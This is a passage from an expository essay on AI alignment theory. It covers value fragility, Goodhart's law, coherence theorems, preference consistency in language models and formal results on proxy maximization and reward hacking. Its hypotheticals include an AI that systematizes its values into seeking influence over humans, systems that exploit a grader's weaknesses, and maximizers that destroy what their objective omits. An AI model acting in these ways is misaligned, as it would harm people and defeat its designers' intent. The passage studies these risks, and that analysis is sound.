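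Having more agents does not solve the problem by itself. Carlsmith imagines staple-maximizers trading and fighting with thumbtack-maximizers, and doubts that this is much better than paperclips alone. Some of the power has to belong to agents that care about the right things. How large a share they need depends on how quickly they are satisfied. B might be able to get 99% of everything it wants from a thousandth of the universe's resources. But if its satisfaction grows in proportion to resources, the same share is worth only a thousandth of the best outcome.

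Different values may also be compatible. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Red cubes would suit them both. They become enemies only if each project might fail for lack of energy, so that each wants all the energy. The conflict also shrinks if one cares a little about how things go by the other's standards, provided this care is strong enough to affect what they do. A person's goodwill toward ants, for example, may be too weak to ever affect their actions.

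So B can't decide whether to worry from the size of the error in A's values alone. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues treat this as a problem in decision theory. They ask when an AI system's imperfect alignment is good enough to justify letting it decide, given uncertainty about the system.

### Whether people would be fatal to one another

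The extremal Goodhart argument applies however little A and B differ, so Carlsmith asks what happens when both are human. He quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who observed that moral systems agree about familiar cases, such as giving to charity or stealing from the poor, because people built those systems to fit the same intuitions. The systems have little in common when taken to the extreme. In Alexander's examples, a utilitarian fills the universe with rats on heroin, and a religious believer spends all their time singing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

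Carlsmith also compares agents whose values are closer. Classical utilitarians, who count both happiness and suffering, share much with negative utilitarians, who care about preventing suffering, including thinking styles and the blogs they read. Yet with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would seek a universe of bliss, while negative utilitarians would seek an empty one. Classical utilitarians might also split over the exact kind of pleasure to produce ("hedonium-1, hedonium-2, etc"), and each faction would regard the others much as people regard the paperclip maximizer. Even one person's values change a little after reading a book or falling in love, so the argument, taken to its conclusion, implies that people can trust only their present selves with the future.

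Carlsmith does not believe this, and says that Yudkowsky doesn't either. He wants to know which premise the two of them should give up.

One candidate is the assumption that people's values would still differ on reflection. People have similar bodies, genes and upbringings, so perhaps their values would converge if they thought carefully. Carlsmith considers this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended properly. It is also hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's explanation of why an AI system's values would go astray, which is that the world corrects an agent's false beliefs but not its goals. Reflection would then be guided by little besides consistency and the values an agent started with, in people as much as in machines. Carlsmith finds the same difficulty in Soares's prediction that the first artificial minds will be messy collections of interconnected parts whose goals depend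 on how they happen to resolve their own tensions, since human minds look rather like that too.

Alternatively, it might be possible to satisfy selfish and partial wishes fully. Once everyone had more than enough for themselves and their families, they could use the rest of the universe for aims they share. But Carlsmith asks why, if human values can saturate in this way, an AI system's values could not do the same.

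A commenter on his essay argued instead that if every powerful newcomer with different values made things worse for those already present, then ordinary population growth would be bad for them, and an individual should prefer a world of 800 million people to one of 8 billion. The commenter thought this was plainly wrong, and concluded that an argument for the danger of AI must contain a mistake if it applies equally to population growth. The commenter acknowledged that the analogy could fail if AI systems were warlike, stood outside human culture or formed a natural coalition against people. The analogy is also limited because most newcomers in history have been about as strong as everyone else.

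Grace proposes thinking of human values as a region, since different people, or the same person after different courses of reflection, would end up with different values. If an AI system's values fell within that region, a future run by the system would be no worse in expectation than one run by other people. Incentives can restrain agents whose values fall in a larger region around it, as they restrain most malicious people, though this larger region probably shrinks as agents become more capable. Grace concludes that the dispute is about whether developers can get an AI system's values close enough to human values, and that nobody knows how close they need to be.

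The comparison with people is evidence against the claim that any difference in values, however small, is fatal. It leaves open whether the values of trained AI systems would fall within the range of human values.

### Missing noses and pink diamonds

Grace also questions whether the boredom example concerns small errors at all. A person who leaves out boredom when writing down human values from memory is like a child who leaves out the nose when drawing a face from memory. A portrait without a nose no longer looks like a normal face, but nobody concludes from this that faces are fragile. Networks that learn faces from many photographs rarely leave out the nose. Grace thinks a network might learn human values about as well, with the serious exception of a system that only pretends to have the values its developers want.

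That is a good reply to the examples in the 2009 essay. It is less effective against Yudkowsky's remark, quoted by Carlsmith, that if someone starts mutating an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness, the value of the result falls off rapidly. However, an error that is small in bytes can be large in meaning. Changing a single plus sign to a minus sign turns a system that promotes happiness into one that promotes misery. Learning from many examples produces other kinds of errors, so a claim about random mutations may not apply to values learned that way.

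Grace's comparison with generated faces has a weakness, because a network that generates a typical face is not searching for an extreme one. The image that a face detector scores highest may look nothing like a person. The comparison is therefore most reassuring about agents that act on what they have learned without searching for whatever fits it best.

Turner imagines two diamond fanatics, one who prefers pink diamonds and one who prefers white. Turner expects that both would make diamonds if they became superintelligent, whereas an AI system that cared about some grader's evaluations of diamonds would not. If so, a person who wanted diamonds would still get a great many from the fanatic with the wrong favourite colour, which means that slightly wrong values do not always produce a worthless outcome.

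The example doesn't depend on the fanatics being contextual agents. A strict maximizer of pink diamonds would also make diamonds, and probably more of them. The outcome is protected because every pink diamond a fanatic makes is also a diamond.

How good the outcome is depends on who judges it. Suppose someone values a white diamond at 1 and a pink one at 0.8. If the pink fanatic makes as many diamonds as the white fanatic would have, this person gets 80% of the best result. Someone who values only white diamonds gets nothing. The same applies to Carlsmith's rival utilitarians. An outsider sees two universes full of pleasure, while each faction sees the other's universe as a waste. Someone who values diamonds because people can wear them would be unhappy with either fanatic if neither left any people.

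Turner's thought experiment refutes the claim that every difference in values ruins the result, since one consistent counterexample is enough to refute a universal claim. Yudkowsky's cases can persuade anyone who shares his reaction to them that leaving out a single value would sometimes be disastrous. But imagined cases can't show which kind of error is common. Yudkowsky's statement about "the vast majority of possible expected utility maximizers" needs some way of weighting the possibilities, as a reader objected in *What is human morals and metamorals*. The minds that evolution or training produces may also be a very unrepresentative sample of those possibilities.

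### Neglect without maximization

Under some conditions, a maximizer provably drives the features it ignores to their minimum. An agent that neglects a feature without maximizing anything has no motive to do that. It might leave a forest standing because it has no particular use for the wood.

The endless repetition in the boredom example also requires a strong preference for the best option. A mind that isn't bored by repetition might choose repeatedly among 1,000 experiences. If it is three times as likely to pick its favourite as any other particular experience, it spends 0.3% of its choices on the favourite. If it is 1,000 times as likely, the share is 50%, and if it is a million times as likely, 99.9%. The mind lacks boredom in all three cases, but its life is monotonous only when it chooses almost like a maximizer.

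Besides its argument about maximizers, *Value is Fragile* makes a simpler one, that valuable things come into being because something that values them works to create them. Forests and people can often survive if an agent leaves them alone, but consciousness in machines might not. Suppose that an AI system keeps redesigning the artificial minds that do its work, and that these minds are conscious at the start. The system doesn't care whether they are conscious, but it isn't trying to remove their consciousness or find the best possible design. If each redesign has a 10% chance of removing whatever makes them conscious, and nothing ever restores it, the chance that they are still conscious after 50 redesigns is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5%.

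An agent with contextual values could cause this loss as easily as a maximizer could, because the damage comes from making many consequential decisions while lacking a value. The agent could even have that value in other situations, if the value was inactive whenever the agent was designing minds. The loss is reversible as long as someone who cares about consciousness can notice the change and has enough power to undo it.

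## Whether agents with contextual values turn into maximizers

Some critics of shard theory accept that it describes young minds fairly well, but they expect a capable agent's contextual values to give way to one consistent goal. A commenter on Turner's post about "nonrobust" values said shard theory describes the middle stage between a collection of simple habits and a "wrapper-mind", and predicted that the wrapper-mind would still come "at the end". The term comes from *wrapper-minds are the enemy* (2022), by the blogger nostalgebraist, and means an agent with a utility function that nothing it learns can change.

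If an agent with contextual values became a maximizer, the classical arguments about Goodhart's law and the fragility of value would apply to it again. This might happen because others exploit its inconsistencies, because it simplifies its values when it thinks about them, or because its values settle into a lasting compromise.

### Money pumps

Suppose an agent prefers pineapple pizza to mushroom, mushroom to onion, and onion to pineapple, and will pay a cent for any swap it likes. It starts with an onion pizza. A trader swaps the onion for mushroom, the mushroom for pineapple, and the pineapple for onion, charging a cent each time. The agent has its onion pizza back and is three cents poorer, and the trader can start again. Philosophers call this a money pump. As Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* points out, there are at least six consistent ways to rank three toppings,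 and an agent with any of them would avoid paying to go in circles. The argument therefore rules out circular preferences but gives no reason to choose one consistent ranking over another.

An agent with contextual values can pay for repeated swaps without being exploited. If it pays a cent on every journey to have mushroom pizza at work and pineapple pizza at home, it may want mushroom for lunch and pineapple for dinner, in which case it gets what it wants both times. The philosopher Adam Bales makes this point about an agent that pays to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple, which might value a banana now and an apple later. Because some utility function fits any behaviour, we can't predict anything from the claim that "a capable agent will maximize expected utility" until someone limits what the function can depend on.

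The alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen gives an example of a real loss that involves no trader. A person doesn't pick up free money on Tuesdays, because they don't care about money that day. On Wednesday they are annoyed about this and try to stop it happening again. If they pass up $10 every Tuesday, they lose $520 a year that they would want on the other six days. They lose out because the money they ignore on Tuesday would still be useful on Wednesday. Wanting to sing only in the shower, by contrast, takes nothing away from the rest of the week. Gillen thinks context-dependent goals are unstable, partly because he believes competent research requires some long-term goals, but he says it is unclear how strong the pressure on such goals is in any given case.

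### What the theorems leave open

Writers on AI safety often cite "coherence theorems", supposedly proofs that an agent must maximize expected utility or else risk choosing a strategy that is worse by its own standards than another it could have had. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), checked the theorems that people usually cite and found none with this conclusion. The best known is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that an agent's preferences match those of some expected-utility maximizer if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

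- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble with X as one of the prizes to the same gamble with Y instead.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gambles between X and Z are better than Y for it and others are worse.

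The theorem is not about exploitation, so anyone who thinks that capable agents will satisfy the axioms needs a separate argument. This is usually a money pump argument, and Thornley thinks that the one for completeness fails.

Someone may be unable to choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg may not help them choose, as it would if they were exactly indifferent. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent with complete preferences has none. If this person holds the egg and the dollar, they might swap both for the album, and later swap the album for the egg alone. They would then have lost a dollar through swaps that were each acceptable to them.

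They can avoid the loss, however, by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. If they gave up the egg and the dollar for the album, they keep the album when someone offers the egg alone. Thornley shows that this policy never requires them to act against a preference, as long as their strict preferences are transitive and they can foresee the trades. The policy also makes their choice between album and egg depend on what they gave up earlier, so an agent can avoid this kind of money pump and still choose according to context.

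A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *There are no coherence theorems* objected that Thornley would need a more compelling case against completeness and against other possible exploitation arguments. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell (2023) argue differently, that an agent with gaps in its preferences would do better by closing them. They picture such an agent as two people, John and David, who own one pizza and swap it only if both approve. John gives anchovy a utility of 1, mushroom 2 and pepperoni 3. David gives mushroom 1, pepperoni 2 and anchovy 3. John vetoes swaps from mushroom to anchovy and David vetoes swaps from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can stay stuck with mushroom although both prefer pepperoni.

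Suppose they will get the first kind of offer on 30 evenings and the second on 60. They sign a contract in which John gives up his veto and a coin toss decides whether David gives up his. On average, anchovy now replaces mushroom on 30 evenings, and pepperoni replaces anchovy on another 30. They eat as much anchovy as before, but 30 mushroom pizzas have become pepperoni, and each of them gains 30 units of utility. From then on, the pair acts like an agent with a single utility function. Wentworth and Lorell list several weaknesses in the argument, including that John and David have to expect the same offers and that they plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade.

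Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid foreseeable losses if it plans ahead. At each choice, it considers the plans it finds acceptable and picks one that none of the others beat at an earlier point. Petersen also asks whether such an agent would gradually come to behave as if it had no gaps, and concludes that some gaps remain however many choices it faces. In one of Petersen's examples, a mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it still doesn't prefer hay over water.

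Even an agent that others could exploit might lose very little. Bales notes that company boards often decide by majority vote, which can make their preferences as circular as the pizza buyer's. On a board of three, Alice and Bob might prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol Y to Z, and Carol and Alice Z to X. Boards nevertheless survive in highly competitive markets. Consistency also doesn't protect an agent from fraud or threats, and making an agent consistent takes effort that could improve it in other ways. Bales expects at most some pressure towards consistency, strongest where others are likely to exploit inconsistency. That pressure could remove the indifference to money on Tuesdays while leaving most contextual values unchanged.

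### When a mind simplifies its own values

An agent might also simplify its values without any threat of loss. In *Value systematization*, Richard Ngo (2023) describes a process in which an agent learns to represent its old values as examples or special cases of simpler and broader ones. He compares it to the way physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity. His clearest example is utilitarianism. A person starts out valuing ordinary kindness, such as being honest, cheering people up and not hurting anyone. They come to see these as ways of increasing welfare, and then care mainly about welfare. They now value honesty only as a means, so they start lying whenever a lie would do more good.

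Ngo thinks an agent trades off simplicity against "conservatism", his term for keeping its existing values and goals. Utilitarians strongly favor simplicity. An AI system that valued emotional connections with people and appearing trustworthy might systematize these values into the simpler goal of gaining influence over humans. The result can also be benign. For example, an AI that valued obedience and human morality might end up aiming to do what people would want under ideal conditions. Ngo thinks the main point missing from discussions of shards is that such a change can leave some of the old values with almost no power.

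This would make the agent subject to Goodhart's law again. The new value agrees with the old ones in the familiar cases from which the agent derived it, but may conflict with them elsewhere. It is therefore a proxy for the old values, and an agent that optimized it hard could bring about outcomes that its earlier self would have hated.

A commenter on Ngo's post argued that a mind that values X, Y and Z for their own sake has no reason to replace them with a simpler value W that generates them. It might use W for quick calculations, but would keep checking the results against X, Y and Z. Ngo replied that the old values are often too vague to check against. Someone whose rule is "don't kill" may approve of pulling a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people to one, disapprove of pushing a man onto the tracks to save the five, and also believe that using a lever or one's hands makes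 no moral difference. Systematizing their values would resolve this conflict, but so could adding an exception to the rule, as another commenter suggested. That commenter compared this to chess experts, whose rules become more detailed with experience. Ngo's argument shows that an agent with contextual values needs some way to settle conflicts, but it need not be a single principle.

The commenter who expects a wrapper-mind argues instead that contextual values are of little help in unfamiliar surroundings. He imagines value-child, the boy from Turner's parable who values working hard, spending a pandemic on a tropical island with a grandmother who bakes cakes and never disciplines him. The boy's habit of avoiding chatty friends is useless there. To get anything done, he must recognize "working hard" as his goal and look for new ways to achieve it. Another commenter replies that something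 already in the boy has to favour adopting that goal and keeping it in mind, so his shards still control his behaviour. The same commenter guesses that few kind children, even philosophically minded ones, give up their kindness for an ideology when they grow up.

The island example shows why a capable agent would extend a value beyond the situations where it learned that value. But the boy can work hard in a new place and still love his grandmother.

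Ngo calls his account very speculative and gives some reasons to expect less systematization in AI systems than in people. People feel a strong urge to systematize their morals but hardly any to systematize their tastes in food. He also suspects that brains need simplicity more than large networks do, because they have less capacity and less data. Training can also narrow values. A system that learned to acquire resources, and was then trained only in settings where money was the sole resource, might end up caring just about money.

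### Bargains between values

Pope suggested in a comment on nostalgebraist's post that, for a human, maximizing expected utility would look like a "negotiated equilibrium" among diverse values rather than a collapse into one narrow value. Whether this differs from maximizing a weighted sum depends on when the negotiation happens.

Suppose a student has ten free hours a week. Spending h hours on work gives the work value a benefit of √h, and spending the rest with friends gives the friendship value a benefit of 2√(10 − h). One standard solution to bargaining between the two values, proposed by the mathematician John Nash, is the split with the highest product of the benefits, which is five hours each. The same split maximizes a weighted sum in which work's benefit counts twice and friendship's once. In general, if a bargain can use coin tosses to choose between options, any bargain that cannot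 be improved for one value without making it worse for another maximizes some weighted sum of the benefits.

The weights can still change with the context. Suppose that work's benefit doubles to 2√h in an exam week. Nash's solution still gives five hours to each activity, but the weights that produce it are now equal. With the old weights, the student would have spent eight hours on work. So a mind that works out a new bargain between its values in each situation need not maximize any one weighted sum of these benefits.

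But it misses out on gains as a result. If the two kinds of week are equally common, the student could work 3.5 hours in ordinary weeks and 6 in exam weeks, instead of 5 in both. Over the two weeks, work's total benefit would rise from 6.71 to 6.77 and friendship's from 8.94 to 9.10. Planning both weeks together increases both benefits, just as John and David both gained from their contract, and the best such plans use the same weights in both weeks. The student's behaviour would still depend on context, with more hours of work before exams, but the rate at which the student trades one benefit against the other would be constant.

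The example treats values as parties that can look ahead and keep promises. Turner's candy rules can do neither. A value that is dormant during the negotiations might also get nothing. Turner has agreed with critics that shard theory has a substantial gap in its account of how simple rules develop into values that negotiate.

If such a deal did form, small errors in it might be tolerable. A commenter, interstice, thought that a bargain among humanlike minds would be more robust than a utility function that someone wrote down directly. The student's case partly supports this, since cutting work's weight by 5% in an ordinary week moves only about a quarter of an hour from work to friends. But if the deal omits friendship entirely, friends get no time at all.

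### Values that have to be revisable

The post's author, nostalgebraist, thinks a fixed goal is the wrong picture of values. People go through crises of faith and come to love things they had never heard of. Caring about something means caring about whatever a part of one's map of the world refers to, and because the map can change, values "have to be revisable like our beliefs". Turner was "extremely happy" with the post and considers wrapper-minds extremely unlikely to come into existence. He adds that a parent who claims to love their child unconditionally may find that they would stop loving the child if a machine turned the child's brain into Napoleon's. He thinks the parent's value was contextual all along, and the parent now describes it more accurately. Pope agreed that a paperclip-maximizing wrapper-mind would be very bad, but did not agree that maximizing expected utility is bad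 in itself.

Being open to revision does not make an agent safe. Donald Hobson, another commenter, imagined a paperclip maximizer that switches to staples if it ever sees a walrus wearing a hat. A fixed goal can also be flexible. Another commenter, Darcey, described a maximizer that has to learn from people what a paperclip is. It learns that paperclips are for holding paper together, so it makes sure that paper and people continue to exist. Darcey still thought this maximizer would be a terrible idea, because people could trick it by calling something else a paperclip.

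The strongest reply to nostalgebraist came from Vladimir Nesov, who agrees that human values are not like a wrapper-mind's goal. Nesov thinks that people, or AI systems like them, should still eventually build wrapper-minds, because managing the universe without them would waste most of what it could offer. An AI system with bad contextual values might build one too. Turner asked what would push a network's values toward those of a wrapper-mind during training, and added that, as far as he knew, nobody had observed a network with a single goal active in every context. Turner's question about training is a good one, but Nesov's scenario also includes agents that build a maximizer on purpose.

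### How consistent language models are

Researchers have begun to measure whether preferences become more consistent as AI systems improve. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and made them choose. They asked each question in both orders, so that a habit of answering "A" would cancel out. Then they fitted a model in which each outcome x has a normally distributed utility with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

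P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the first outcome about 84% of the time.

More capable models fitted this description better. Random answers would produce circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but in the largest models the rate was below 1%. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

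*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the fitting procedure with seven newer models and four subjects: religion, animals, countries and policy. On average, a single ranking predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit. Model size mattered little, since the small Qwen3.5-9B reached 93.6% and Qwen3.6-Plus 95.6%. However, the paper reports that these preferences did not influence behaviour as incentives would.

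In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) set a harder test. They took outcomes from the 2025 study and used a language model to write three better and three worse versions of each. After checks, they kept 100 of these seven-step ladders. They had each model choose between every step and each of 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose the steps of one ladder over one statement. A curve passes if the model never chooses a better version less often than a worse one. The table shows the percentage of curves that passed for three sizes of GPT-5.4, with step-by-step reasoning off and on.

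| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped at every size, but the largest model did worse than the middle one. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent the models are. The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because a curve fails if it dips at any one of its six steps. If each step had an independent 94% chance of going the right way, only 69% of curves would pass. The test can also be too lenient, since a model that ignores the statements and always answers "A" produces a flat curve, which passes. A model with consistent but unusual preferences could fail, because the researchers kept only ladders that another model, GPT-5.5, ranked in the intended order.

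These results count against the idea that language models have no stable preferences at all. They are much weaker evidence about contextual values, because nearly all the questions come from one kind of situation, a survey about states of the world. A model could answer every survey consistently and still have different preferences when writing code.

### Consistency without a hard search

A person with a consistent ranking of flats might choose the one that looks best out of five, or out of a trillion. Their preferences are equally coherent in both cases, but the optimizer's curse is much worse with a trillion.

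An incoherent agent can also search hard. The pizza buyer with circular tastes might design computer chips by comparing a billion layouts in a faulty simulator, and would probably pick one that exploits the fault. A chess program has one consistent aim and searches a huge number of positions, but it considers only legal moves, so it never tries to win by unplugging its opponent. An argument that capable agents become consistent therefore does not by itself show that they will seek the extremes of a proxy. That also depends on which options they search, how thoroughly they search them, and whether their preferences concern results or ways of acting, such as never telling a lie.

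Consistent goals make it easier for an agent to do one dangerous thing, which is to gather resources now for use later. An agent that keeps the same goal all week can spend Monday acquiring computing power for a wider search on Tuesday. It has less reason to do this if it expects to want something else on Tuesday.

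## Theorems on agents that fully maximize an incomplete objective

Researchers have turned parts of the classical arguments into theorems. A proof shows which premises the conclusion needs, though it can't show that those premises are true of any real agent. An agent with contextual values escapes a theorem only if it violates at least one of its premises.

### A world with a limited budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who relies on a robot to change the world. The person cares about several features of the world, each measured by a number. More of any feature is better, each has a lowest possible level, and a budget limits how much of everything the world can contain at once. The person can't list everything they care about, so they give the robot a proxy that includes only some of the features and rises with each of those. The robot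 changes the world bit by bit until the proxy can't go any higher.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every feature the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible level. Suppose an omitted feature were still above its minimum. Lowering it slightly would leave the proxy unchanged and free some resources, and using those to increase a feature the proxy includes would raise the proxy. So the proxy was not yet at its maximum. Russell had remarked that an optimizer will often push the variables its objective ignores to extreme values. In this model it always does, and the extreme is always the minimum, because every feature uses up some resources.

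The assumption about the budget can fail when an unmentioned feature helps to produce a mentioned one, because lowering the unmentioned feature may then free no resources. For example, a robot that maximizes a factory's output has a reason to keep the workers healthy, at least while it needs them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, so the best state has 5 of each, a total value of 20. Suppose that no feature can fall below zero and that the system starts with 2 each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and well-being, a total of 16. If the proxy is revenue plus engagement, the system ends with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and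 no diversity or well-being, a total of 14.1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own run, true value rises at first and then falls, and it eventually falls whichever two features the proxy includes.

### When neglect makes things worse

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that losing the unmentioned features need not be bad overall. They propose a condition under which it is, which they call compactness. It means that, for any level of true value, no feature can grow or shrink without limit among the states that reach that level within the budget. This typically holds when each further unit of a feature is worth less or costs more than the last. They prove that under this condition, maximizing any incomplete proxy can end in a state as bad as you like, provided some unmentioned feature can fall low enough.

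In *Against Proxy Optimization*, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, Sven Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. Neth uses a world with two features, happiness x and beauty y. True value is x + y, neither feature can fall below zero, and the budget requires 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a true value of about 6.64. If the proxy is happiness alone, maximizing it gives a happiness of log₂ 19, or about 4.25, and a beauty of 0, so true value is about 4.25.

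Whether this is a loss depends on where the world started. True value falls from 6 to 4.25 if the start was (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it was (2, 2). Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain why value falls in only one of them. The damage is limited because beauty can't fall below zero. If it could fall to −10, happiness would rise only to 4.32 and true value would end at about −5.7.

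Compactness is too strong because it excludes any measure of value with a floor. Rescaling x + y with an S-shaped curve, so that it always lies between 0 and 1, would not change how states rank, and maximizing happiness would still do harm from (3, 3). But every state would then be above the floor, however low its beauty, so compactness would fail.

Neth proposes two conditions instead:

- Minimal Balance: in every feasible state with the highest true value, at least one unmentioned feature is above its minimum.
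- Actual Balance: some unmentioned feature is above its minimum at the start, and every feasible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the start.

Given the first theorem, Minimal Balance implies that maximizing the proxy misses the best state, and Actual Balance implies that maximizing it leaves the world worse than it was. In the example, states without beauty have a value of at most 4.25, so Actual Balance holds when the world starts at (3, 3), where value is 6, and fails when it starts at (2, 2), where value is 4. Neth's conditions also require less of true value. Actual Balance needs only some ordering of states from better to worse, and Minimal Balance needs only a set of best states.

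Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. The theorem predicts that the neglected feature will end at its minimum, and Actual Balance adds the judgement that this would be worse than the status quo. Yudkowsky's cases of minds without boredom or consciousness combine the same kind of prediction and judgement. Neth defends the judgement by arguing that the world is already at least somewhat well-rounded. For instance, a university department that maximizes its number of publications may gain by accepting slightly less significant papers, but no number of worthless papers would make up for losing significance altogether. This seems right for many features people care about, but it has to be argued for each one.

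All these results are about the end of the process. Neth acknowledges that they don't show how quickly the world gets there, or by what route. The table shows one possible route from (3, 3), in which the agent first uses the rest of the budget and then gives up only as much beauty as it must.

| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
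| 4.2 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

On this route, an agent that stopped when happiness reached 4 would make 80% of the possible gain in the proxy and leave the world as good as it was at the start. Making the last 20% of the gain lowers true value by 1.75.

### What the theorem requires of the agent

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof uses only the fact that the proxy ends at its maximum, and they stress that the result holds whatever algorithm the robot uses. The robot need not contain a utility function or compare plans. It could be a company, a market or a collection of habits, as long as it keeps raising the proxy until no feasible change would raise it further. Neth notes that philosophers dispute whether AI systems are utility maximizers, and sets the dispute aside.

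*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes a similar point about language models. An optimizer can exploit its grader's weaknesses without representing them. If someone generates many answers and keeps those with the highest scores, answers that exploit the grader's mistakes become more common, even though nothing in the process searches for mistakes. So Turner's distinction between the motives of the child who wants approval and the child who wants to work doesn't settle whether the theorem applies.

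Full maximization is still a demanding condition. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) studies an agent that responds only partly to its evaluation. It adapts a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom that explains why employees neglect work their employers can't measure. The agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several aspects of quality, with diminishing returns on each, and the evaluation covers only some of them. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, and the rest of its behaviour follows what its designer wants. Wang and Huang prove that for any λ strictly between 0 and 1, the result is worse than the best the agent could do, and the unmeasured aspects never get more effort than they should.

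The size of the loss varies widely. Suppose two aspects matter equally, the evaluation covers only one of them, the agent has ten units of effort, and e units spent on an aspect produce √e of quality in it. Ideally, each aspect gets five units.

| λ | Effort on the measured aspect | Effort on the unmeasured aspect | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 23% |

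An agent that partly shares its designer's values therefore neglects the unmeasured aspect but does not abandon it. Wang and Huang assume only that the agent behaves as if it maximized a weighted sum, whatever its internal process. They suggest testing this assumption by varying the agent's budget and checking whether its choices remain consistent. An agent whose trade-offs shifted with the context might fail the test, and the proof would then not apply to it.

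### How much a designer would have to specify

In the models so far, the harm comes from features the objective leaves out. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about the designer's wishes an objective must contain for a very capable agent to maximize it safely. They consider outcome objectives, which score results rather than the actions that led to them. The designer fixes the objective in advance. The agent then learns how the world works and picks the policy with the highest expected score.

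To define a catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues use two baselines. The contemporary value is the best that a policy can achieve on average if it reflects no information about the world or the designer's wishes. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network, for example, will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value is what results when a fully capable agent maximizes an objective that contains no information about the designer's wishes. A superintelligent robot that maximized the output of a random network would rearrange the world to do so, and people would probably not survive. They consider cases where the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value is well above it. They choose a safety threshold between the two values and call anything below it catastrophic.

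Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information that the objective must carry if the agent's result is to reach the threshold on average:

bits needed ≥ (1/a) × KL(t, b).

Here t is the threshold, and b is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. KL is the two-outcome formula for KL divergence, with t as the new probability, b as the reference probability and logarithms to base 2. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over the ways the world might be, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried. The attainability a is the highest of these chances.

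The factor 1/a appears because the designer doesn't know which outcomes the agent can reach. If only one outcome in a million is within reach, the designer needs to list about a million good outcomes for the agent to expect to find one it can reach.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5, b is 0.01 and attainability is one in a million. The KL term is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.33 bits, so the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits. If the designer supplies them by choosing one outcome from each pair in a series, and the pairs are picked without regard to the designer's wishes, each choice conveys at most one bit, so the designer has to make at least 2.3 million choices.

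That is a lot of work for one person, but 2.3 million bits is only about 290 kilobytes, roughly the text of a short novel. Marklund and colleagues reach much larger figures for a coding agent that runs a company's software. They treat an outcome as a complete record of everything the agent will observe, and suppose that specifying one might take terabytes and that the list would need millions or billions of entries. For the KL term to reach a terabyte with a threshold of 0.5, b would have to be about 2^(−16 trillion), so safe outcomes would have to be extremely rare among random ones. They may be that rare if an outcome is a record of every observation and nearly all such records are gibberish, but then the result depends heavily on how one counts outcomes.

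It depends even more on the assumption that rewards are independent across outcomes, so that learning one outcome is good gives no information about any other. Even if a designer approved of a world with a working power grid, we would have to ask again about the same world with one lamp switched off. Real preferences are not independent in this way, and both people and networks generalize from one case to similar ones.

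Marklund and colleagues partly relax the assumption by grouping outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell are equally good, while different cells remain independent. The same bound then holds, except that a is now the chance of reaching the most attainable cell. They argue that this needn't help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. If that is exactly true, and each policy leads to one certain outcome, a cell is no easier to reach than a single outcome in it.

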